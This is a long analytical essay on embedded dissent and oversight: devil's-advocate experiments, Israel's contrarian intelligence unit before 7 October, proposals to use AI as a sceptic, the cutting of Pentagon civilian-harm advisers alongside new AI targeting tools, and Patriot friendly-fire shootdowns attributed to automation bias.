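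Two of these invented colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their own view.

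The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate has less effect because people assume the advocate doesn't believe the arguments. Some groups knew that their advocate disagreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate agreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's opinion. Other groups had a sincere dissenter, who typed the same script. Only the groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions to the management problem they were discussing, and their solutions were also more creative. The advocate known to agree with the position did no better than the other two.

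If this holds outside the laboratory, people may discount any embedded checker's objections, even sincere ones, because they know objecting is the checker's job.

Commanders would sometimes be right to discount a red team's warning. To use invented numbers, say the chance of an enemy attack in the coming month is 1%. An ordinary analyst warns before half of all real attacks and in 2% of quiet months, so the analyst's warning raises the chance to about 20%. A red team ordered to argue against the official view warns before 90% of real attacks but also in 60% of quiet months. Its warning raises the chance to only 1.5%, so a commander who hears only that the red team has objected again learns very little.

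But a warning usually comes with reasons, which people can judge for themselves. In Nemeth's experiments, the assigned dissenter and the real one gave the same reasons, and in one condition people knew that both believed what they argued. This calculation therefore can't fully explain the result. Nemeth suggests that people argue differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

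### Replies to Nemeth

Both experiments counted thoughts or solutions, and neither tested whether a group reached the right answer. The devil's advocate was also a stranger with a script who could not answer questions or bring new evidence, whereas a red team can do both over weeks of planning.

A later study, *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), gave the advocate more freedom and used a problem with a correct solution, a murder mystery in which each group member held a clue that the others lacked. Roberto (2012) reports that groups did much better when the researchers asked one person to question assumptions and encourage different thinking. The advocate only had to get people to say what they knew, rather than persuade them of an unpopular view, and an assigned questioner may be quite good at getting people to share information.

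Real disagreement still seems to work better than devil's advocacy when a group already has a favourite. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, while in others one member preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite.

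Real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups deciding how to divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing choice. A commander might therefore do better to give the red-team post to an officer who already doubts the plan, though Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the title would make even this officer somewhat less effective.

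Nemeth describes another option in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, people who have decided to buy a stock spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and must defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. It also makes planners question their own decisions, which fits Gerber's proposal to train all planners to test assumptions.

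How far these experiments apply to a headquarters is uncertain. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while studies inside real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Most experimental groups consisted of students, and the experiments left out leadership. That omission matters a great deal for the military, where everyone in the room knows that one person makes the final decision.

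### The Israeli unit that warned before 7 October

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence service had thought war unlikely. In 1974 military intelligence followed the official inquiry's advice and created a unit to contradict its own assessments. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, the unit's nickname is an Aramaic phrase meaning "the opposite turned out to be true".

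By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the unit's commander also held a lower rank than before and that the unit had lost its relevance.

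Four times in one week, its head nevertheless challenged the official view that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September 2023, spoke at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day to the head of military intelligence. Hamas attacked ten days after the last warning.

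This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, after the attack. Israel's Channel 12 obtained the letter, and the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays Channel 12's report. The officer had an obvious interest in showing that he had warned people, but he gave exact dates and said he had circulated the papers widely, so others could easily have exposed a false claim.

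In the quoted passages of his letter, he predicts a confrontation soon but gives no date and doesn't describe a mass invasion. According to the headline of the Channel 12 report, which Hanauer and Connell cite in translation, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". He seems to have been right about Hamas's intentions without foreseeing the scale of its attack. Even if his superiors had believed him, they would still have had to decide how many troops to move, where to send them and for how long.

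Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone acted on his warnings. He evidently believed what he argued, but Nemeth's second experiment suggests that this might not have helped someone with his title. People with no such title fared just as badly, so the title may not explain why he was ignored. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported men with maps examining the ground by the fence and digging holes, and superiors told them the men were farmers. One senior commander threatened a soldier with a court-martial if she went on talking about "nonsense". When a sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas had practised a captured plan for a large attack, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

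Sincerity was not enough to persuade leaders either. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of extra staff in the devil's advocate unit would have convinced leaders who were so sure of their view of Hamas. They may be right, although a larger unit might have had time to connect its strategic argument with the soldiers' reports of digging. The general claim that Hamas wanted a confrontation was a reason to take the digging seriously, and the digging was evidence that the claim was more than a contrarian exercise.

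The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, woke at 3:30 on the morning of the attack and then made the first known request by a senior leader for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza. The army had kept a unit for producing contrary opinions for nearly 50 years, but no rule required anyone to answer them.

### Asking an AI to be the sceptic

Recent proposals would bring AI into red teaming in two ways. One, from Gerber, is to teach planners to look for faults in AI planning software, which can reproduce biases in its training data, obscure how it reached an answer and give confident answers based on unchecked assumptions. The basic training could take as little as two hours, but Gerber reports no test of it. Two hours may not protect planners from automation bias, since the doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had taken a 20-hour course.

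The other idea is to have an AI question the staff's reasoning. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the Army's Command and General Staff College, proposes a "Chief Skeptic" that would make planners compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations and replace phrases such as "it's likely" with numerical probabilities. They think it would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, by making leaders consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. That claim benefits from hindsight, and they report no trial. Leaders can also dismiss an AI's hypothesis as easily as a sergeant's.

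The US Marine Corps Forces Reserve tried ChatGPT as the red team in a wargame, and Stephen Houghton described the results in 2023. The output looked impressive at first, but the recommendations didn't form a coherent strategy. Oren cites this as evidence that AI can't yet replace human planners, but the evidence is now weak because models have improved greatly since 2023. ChatGPT was also playing the enemy, which is a different task from finding the weak assumption in a friendly plan.

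Civilian researchers have tested AI in the sceptic's role. Chiang and colleagues gave groups a risk-prediction task and added a language model that challenged their conclusions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that groups examined the information more carefully and that their decisions could improve under the right conditions. Of the experiments, this one is the most relevant to AI oversight, because the model could generate arguments against an AI's recommendation as well as against the majority's opinion.

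Military staffs also have ranks, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. They put 48 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told them that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group did two tasks by online chat: choosing a candidate for promotion and choosing a business partner. In one of each group's tasks, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

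When the AI took part, people were more satisfied with both the discussion (5.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.10) and the decision (5.89, compared with 5.31). They didn't feel significantly safer about speaking up. The study can't show whether the AI improved the decisions, because it measured what people thought of them and not whether they were right.

In a larger experiment with 96 people, described in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) let the junior member of each group send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer. The juniors did take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. A headquarters therefore can't assume that an anonymous channel through an AI will reassure its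 junior officers.

An AI sceptic has some advantages over a human one. It has no career or working relationships with the planners to protect. It can also argue for almost any position, whereas people often argue badly for views they don't hold. Using one saves staff time as well. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) describes a model that produced 15 reasonable objections to a business school's plan, work that would normally take skilled staff days.

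But everyone knows that the AI objects because someone told it to, which is what seemed to make the devil's advocate less effective in Nemeth's experiments. Fifteen objections to every plan could also wear planners out, as repeated alerts do to hospital staff. And the red team at Central Command already had plenty of objections in 2013. It needed planners who had to answer them, and making objections easier to produce would not have provided that.

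## Civilian-harm advisers in US targeting teams

In 2022 the US Department of Defense decided to give its commands advisers on civilian harm, who could ask, for example, whether a building on a target list was full of civilians. It planned 166 posts. The advisers' questions were more urgent than those of Central Command's red team in 2013, which challenged assumptions that would take years to prove wrong. The advisers were not AI specialists, but they checked targeting as a whole, including staff's use of AI tools. Only about two dozen of them remained when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, although the generals they advised had wanted to keep them.

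### Why the Pentagon created the posts

In 2015 a US gunship fired for more than an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The strike team had mistaken the building for a Taliban target. In one week of March 2017, according to ProPublica, a drone attack on a Syrian mosque killed about 50 people, a strike on a Syrian school full of displaced families killed 40, and a bombing in Mosul collapsed a building and killed more than 100. During the withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, a missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

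Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), which set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of fiscal year 2025 (30 September 2025). CIVIC, an advocacy group, and the Stimson Center, a think tank, called the plan an "unprecedented commitment" in a joint review (2024).

According to the plan, targeting staff had concentrated on the enemy and put fewer resources into understanding what a strike would do to civilians. The plan also described misidentification as a frequent cause of civilian harm and attributed it partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

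### Where an adviser could object

Roughly speaking, a targeting staff turns a commander's objectives into a list of targets, chooses weapons, gets a decision, carries out the strike and then assesses it. The plan put advisers at several of these steps. Central Command was to get 16 of the 166 posts: seven civilian-harm officers, another officer to work with allies, two analysts of the civilian environment, two red teamers and four people to assess harm after strikes.

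Suppose staff want to bomb a warehouse where an armed group keeps weapons. The civilian-harm officer joins first, during planning, and can object that the plan sets no goals for protecting people in the area. While staff develop the target, the civilian-environment analysts can point out that the warehouse shares a water main with a hospital. The Pentagon eventually wanted four such analysts at each command, including a civil engineer and an urban planner. A red teamer can ask whether the warehouse belongs to the armed group, or whether someone saw men carrying long objects and assumed they were rifles. After the strike, the assessment team works out whether civilians died and why, which may change the next strike.

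Red teaming was to be "continuous", so red teamers could object at any point. But none of these advisers could stop a strike. The plan defines a red team as "decision-support" staff who can act as a devil's advocate. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), the instruction that turned the plan into standing policy, gives advisers no veto in its rules for planning and targeting, and leaves it to commanders to take precautions beyond the law of war "as they deem appropriate".

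The law of war binds a commander whatever an adviser thinks. But the plan was carefully worded to avoid presenting its measures as legal duties, so an adviser who lost an argument about extra precautions usually could not say that the commander was breaking the law.

Some commanders still listened to their advisers. Wes Bryant, who was chief of civilian-harm assessments at the programme's central office, worked closely with the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs some of the military's most sensitive missions. In notes that ProPublica reviewed, he described its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, as "incredibly supportive" of the three advisers there. Bradley ordered reviews of strikes that had killed civilians by mistake and used the findings to require changes. Bryant had little reason to flatter Bradley, and later found it hard to watch him defend a second strike on an alleged drug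 boat, which killed survivors of the first.

Central Command also brought red teamers and civilian-environment analysts into its targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, a series of strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Department of War's (the Pentagon's) *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The report does not give how many targets these specialists questioned or how many strikes changed as a result.

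In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, partly because some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation. As a result, no one can calculate what share of problems these advisers caught or how often their advice was heeded, and the case that they prevented deaths rests mostly on the opinion of people who worked with them.

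### Behind schedule before the cuts

The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the plan and published the results in May 2026. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, though an appendix to the same evaluation lists six and five. By the end of September 2025 it had fully completed none. (The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, disagreed and said that the first objective had been complete since December 2024.)

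An objective could be labelled "mostly complete" even when most of its work was not on track. It got this label if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete, and an action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible for it had finished or were on track, even if they were running late. Suppose an objective has ten actions, each of which ten organisations must carry out. If only six organisations are on track with each of six actions, and nobody has started the other four actions, the objective is "mostly complete" with 36 of its 100 tasks on track.

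Several problems began before the cuts. Officials from 14 organisations had trouble finding and training qualified people, partly because government hiring was slow and the military had no career track for the work. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. It tracked progress with a tool that relied on organisations' own reports, and one official called the data incomplete and inaccurate.

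The Pentagon would probably have missed its deadline even without the cuts. Few commands had practised assessing civilian harm, and user testing showed that a planned database of civilian-harm incidents was still unusable, although the inspector general elsewhere described it as on track for first use in October 2025.

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed to eliminate or greatly shrink the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the military behaved as if he had. An official at one command said that it had largely got rid of its advisers and their duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The steering committee stopped meeting. The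 Army, which had revived red-team training in 2023 after closing its earlier school, stopped paying for the instructors and for the database.

The center had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. That is a reduction of more than three quarters, though the Department of War calls it about two thirds. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one, though the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran.

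A later ProPublica investigation, published in Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), puts the original team at 16. The 2022 plan had 16 posts, so perhaps only ten were ever filled at once. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people for the work.

### Commanders who wanted to keep their critics

Soon after taking office, Hegseth asked the heads of the military's major commands to choose between keeping the programme running with 65% fewer staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, according to a memo that ProPublica reviewed. The two in charge of nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command also pressed to keep all 16 of its posts.

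This is unusual support for people whose job is partly to object. Commanders may have valued the advisers more for their information than for their objections. Central Command warned that losing them would increase the risk of misidentifying targets and reduce its knowledge of the battlefield. A missile that hits a school because of such an error also fails to hit a military target. Like Huising's health physicists, the advisers offered useful help as well as rules.

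The commanders' praise was also meant to persuade Hegseth, who cared about "lethality". Central Command told his staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and Bryant suggested renaming the office the "Center for Precision Warfare". Still, so many commanders probably wouldn't have defended advisers who merely got in their way, particularly when they could have pleased Hegseth by letting them go.

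The Joint Staff sided with the commanders and warned that cuts would make failed strikes and civilian casualties more likely. When the inspector general repeated this warning, the Joint Staff explained that the wording came from its own appeal against the cuts. The Army was the main exception. In February 2025, its acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

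Hegseth's objection was more about the purpose of the military. He later promised a gathering of generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". There was also a general budget order, which CERL (2025), a centre for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, describes as a percentage cut to everything outside 17 priorities. Hegseth suggested he was looking for non-lethal programmes that weakened readiness to fight.

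The money at stake was small for the Pentagon. Officials put the center's budget at $7 million a year and the cost of all the civilian-protection work at about $80 million. Nothing in these accounts suggests anyone compared these sums with the cost of preventing the same mistakes another way.

The best argument for the cuts is probably that the advisers duplicated existing safeguards. Critics of the programme told ProPublica that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders slow to adapt. Military lawyers and intelligence analysts do check targets, and another check takes time. But those checks were in place at Kunduz and Kabul, so the critics need to explain why they would work better now. Hegseth had also dismissed the top military lawyers a month after taking charge, which makes it harder to argue that existing safeguards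 were enough.

### What counts as keeping the center open

Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the center. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the center requirement, but it was still in force a year later. The DoD Inspector General therefore recommended a plan for complying with the law, covering the staff and tools needed and the risks of doing without them.

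Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered in December 2025 that no such plan was necessary. The Pentagon had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties, as the law required, and the center still had full-time staff. Colby added that the center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and that both were under review. The Joint Staff also maintained that the Pentagon was meeting its legal duties. The inspector general was not satisfied, because the law also requires the senior official to oversee compliance and gives the center specific tasks. Both of the evaluation's recommendations remained unresolved.

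Bryant believes the center survives mainly so that the Pentagon can claim to be following the law, which is close to a symbolic role. He has reason to be biased, since he lost his job after criticising the cuts in newspapers. But Colby's reply gives him some support, because Colby relied on the center having staff and did not explain how nine people would do the work. A current defence official also told The Intercept that Bryant's account was right (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026).

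The annual report shows that the center trained 212 people in the basics, certified others to assess civilian harm and wrote ten guidance notes during the fiscal year. During the 2025 air campaign in Yemen, it advised Central Command on which local organisations gave reliable reports of civilian deaths. It also drew up a plan to send extra people, but the campaign ended before it could send them.

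The center later produced a classified study of that campaign. Officials disagree about how much access it had. One told The Intercept that the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes, and Bryant called its contribution to the study "nominal". Bryant was on leave when the study began in August 2025, so the current official is the better witness on this point.

### Faster data and fewer people

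The center was building two kinds of AI tools while it was losing staff, which raises the question of whether the Pentagon was replacing its advisers with software.

The first was an addition to the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled platform for targeting and other military work. Among other things, the system gives staff a shared map of an operation. The center developed a layer for this map that shows the civilian environment, and sent a targeting specialist to Army exercises to adapt the layer for work with NATO allies.

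The layer could prevent some mistakes before an adviser needs to object, because the person choosing a target can see a school on the screen. Its value depends on someone keeping the information accurate and up to date.

The second tool was an AI assistant. The center built it by adding its own material on civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, so that military staff could analyse civilian data quickly. It then tested a version that worked with Maven during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps' civil affairs staff, who deal with the local population, spent 97% less time validating information about the civilian environment.

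The 97% figure measures only time. The Department of War does not report how many errors the staff found with and without the assistant, how much information they checked or how long the work took before. Data in an exercise may also be tidier than in a war. The Intercept describes the 97% as a saving on producing civilian assessments, which is broader than the validation step described in the annual report.

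Speed can be worth some loss of accuracy here. A 97% time saving would let staff check about 33 times as many places. As an invented example, suppose 150 of the 3,000 buildings near possible targets have changed use since the last survey. Staff working by hand have time to check 100 buildings chosen at random, which will include about 5 of the changed ones. If they spot 90% of those, they find 4 or 5. With the assistant they can check all 3,000, and even if they spot only 60% of the changes, they find 90 changed buildings.

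The 60 changes they miss are dangerous because those buildings now all count as validated. Before, most of them would have been unchecked, and a careful planner might have looked at them again. Automation bias could make the planner less likely to do so now, so the Pentagon needs to know the assistant's error rate as well as its speed.

No source shows that anyone intended the assistant to replace the advisers. Nobody quoted in The Intercept's article claims that the staff cuts and the AI tools were causally linked, although the headline mentions them together. Officials cited priorities and redundancy as reasons for the cuts. In the exercise, the assistant helped an Army corps' civil affairs staff, not the advisers the commands had lost, and the annual report describes the benefit as freeing the civil affairs staff for other tasks.

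Software might still replace advisers without anyone planning it. Three other Army corps asked for improved versions of the assistant, and a command with one adviser left will be tempted to rely on whatever is available. It could then check its data faster than before but have nobody responsible for telling a general that the target looks wrong.

When the Pentagon cancelled the database of civilian-harm incidents, it also gave up a likely way to fix errors at their source. Analysts could have used the database to look for mistakes that recur across many strikes and to correct the procedures behind them. The Pentagon cut the checkers as well, so this doesn't fit the usual pattern in which one substitutes for the other.

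### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian health officials soon reported more than 165 dead, most of them under 12. The death toll in later American reports is more than 150, mostly children.

President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible for the attack on the school. The next day the open-source investigators Bellingcat said they had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. By August, Defense One was describing the attack as a US airstrike.

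The school stands a few yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building was once part of that base. Maps have marked it as a school since at least 2013. As of August, the Pentagon had not published its investigation, but early reports about it blamed outdated American intelligence. If those reports are right, the attackers hit the building they meant to hit but had misidentified it.

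These accounts don't establish whether AI helped choose or check the target. It could have, since the military uses Maven for targeting and a system that drew on an old record could pass the mistake along. But people have made the same kind of mistake without AI, so blaming the software would require evidence from the investigation.

Former staff of the programme told ProPublica that under the old arrangements, advisers would have begun months earlier to map where Iranian civilians lived and gathered. They would also have updated the no-strike list, which covers places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack. ProPublica could not establish whether the Minab school was on the list. If it was missing, an analyst comparing the list with public maps might have noticed the omission, but if it was listed, the failure happened later and more mapping might not have helped.

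A full team could easily have missed the school too. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions in the war. Four of the 16 planned posts at Central Command were for red teamers and civilian-environment analysts, or about 3,400 munitions per person. Several munitions can be used on one target, and staff can prepare many targets in advance, but four people could not have examined every strike closely. They would have done more good by correcting the lists and maps that everyone else used than by reviewing individual strikes.

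The advisers would also have needed someone to listen to them, and one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. But correcting the no-strike list doesn't require an adviser to win an argument during an operation, so a correction might have been accepted where an objection to a particular strike would have been rejected. The advisers could have made the attack less likely, but it is impossible to say by how much.

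Officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon prevented the center from investigating major incidents, including Minab.

The overall death toll doesn't show whether the cuts led to more civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The monitoring group Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the Yemen campaign alone.

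But the administration had also made it easier to authorise strikes, widened the range of targets and ordered far more attacks. Strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. More civilians would probably have died even if every adviser had stayed. The Yemen campaign also took place while the cuts were under way, when Central Command still had a team assessing civilian harm.

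### Seventy posts on offer

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a new proposal to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff. That is 35% of the original number, so it amounts to the first option in the 2025 poll, which most commanders had chosen but Hegseth had not. The same commanders endorsed it again. Under the proposal, regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Army leaders had wanted to abolish the center, while the Joint Staff had defended it.

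Colby wrote that the smaller programme would cover investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims. This work matters to victims and can teach commanders something, but it all happens after a strike, so advisers who do nothing else cannot question a target beforehand. It is unclear how many of the 70 would be analysts or red teamers.

In the meantime, without a full team of advisers, Cooper has tried to get his forces to take more care. On 26 May he sent them a memo on their duty to protect civilians, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The memo may influence how they treat a doubtful target, but they won't learn from it that a former naval building is now a school.

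ProPublica reported in August that the programme could soon return in part. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation when a multinational group on protecting civilians, which it had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Hegseth does not appear to have announced a decision on the 70 posts since then. Colby told the inspector general that the Pentagon would finish reviewing its civilian-harm policy by 31 December 2026.

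## Patriot missile crews who could overrule an automated system

A civilian-harm adviser may have days to question a target, but in March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether a symbol on their screen was a missile. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado with two men aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

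Patriot is a ground-based system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. It ran on conventional software rather than machine learning. Its operators were only partly embedded checkers, because they also ran the system they were checking. But overruling it was part of their job, and several investigations looked into why they didn't.

### What the crews saw

Each battery had two operators, who watched a digital map with icons for friends, foes and unknowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot could not fire until an operator approved. In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it. An operator could also abort a missile in flight. A tactical director at battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries.

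The Tornado had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, reports that Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

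The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link showing the wider air picture. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it also thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. If the power failure disabled every mode, the missing codes made no difference.

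The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower for a war against Iraq. The crew were fully trained, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

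US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado was lost, some units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to give commanders a second look. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes how this arrangement contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's assessment of the two shootdowns.

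The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, apparently meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

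The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This and Hawley's account may describe the same order, since Hawley calls the instruction to bring launchers to ready "tantamount to an order to engage".

Central Command also found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Agreement from a second Patriot radar was therefore weak evidence, because that radar could have been helping to cause the error. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor would have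 been much stronger evidence.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would be disciplined, so the tactical director seems to have narrowly avoided becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

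The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's defence against missiles in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

With that ratio, even a very low error rate can be dangerous. Patriot units shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 flights, yet 2 of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. With about 60 Patriot units in the war, most crews would never have fired at a friendly aircraft, and they would have concluded from their own experience that the system could be trusted.

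They could have learned more by looking at each type of warning separately. All nine successful engagements were against ballistic missiles. The only one of the 11 classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it shows why crews shouldn't trust the system against one threat because of its good record against another.

Near misses were also more common than the shootdowns suggest. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery without hurting anyone.

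### Why Hawley thinks the override existed only on paper

Hawley's argument starts with how automation changes the operator's job. Under manual control, operators find a target, assess it and fire, so they have to follow what is happening. When software does all this, they become monitors who must notice its mistakes and step in. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, and the remaining tasks may not make a job that anyone can do well.

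Patriot's automatic mode made this worse. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the sky was more crowded and mistakes were more likely. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision short of stopping it.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite vigilance research from 1982 which found that even highly motivated operators struggle to keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Hawley and colleagues add that making operators keep a log, a common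 remedy, doesn't solve the problem because people can write entries without thinking about them.

The general in charge of Army air defence described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone who has not been following the situation has to work out what is happening before judging whether the software is right, which can easily take the whole minute.

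Hawley argues that training taught crews to trust the system instead of preparing them for this, as it should have. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. After Patriot won praise for its performance against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing crews' training and experience. Crews practised set drills and passed by carrying them out correctly, which they could do without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong.

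Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The official requirement for "positive human control" could amount to having "a warm body" at the controls.

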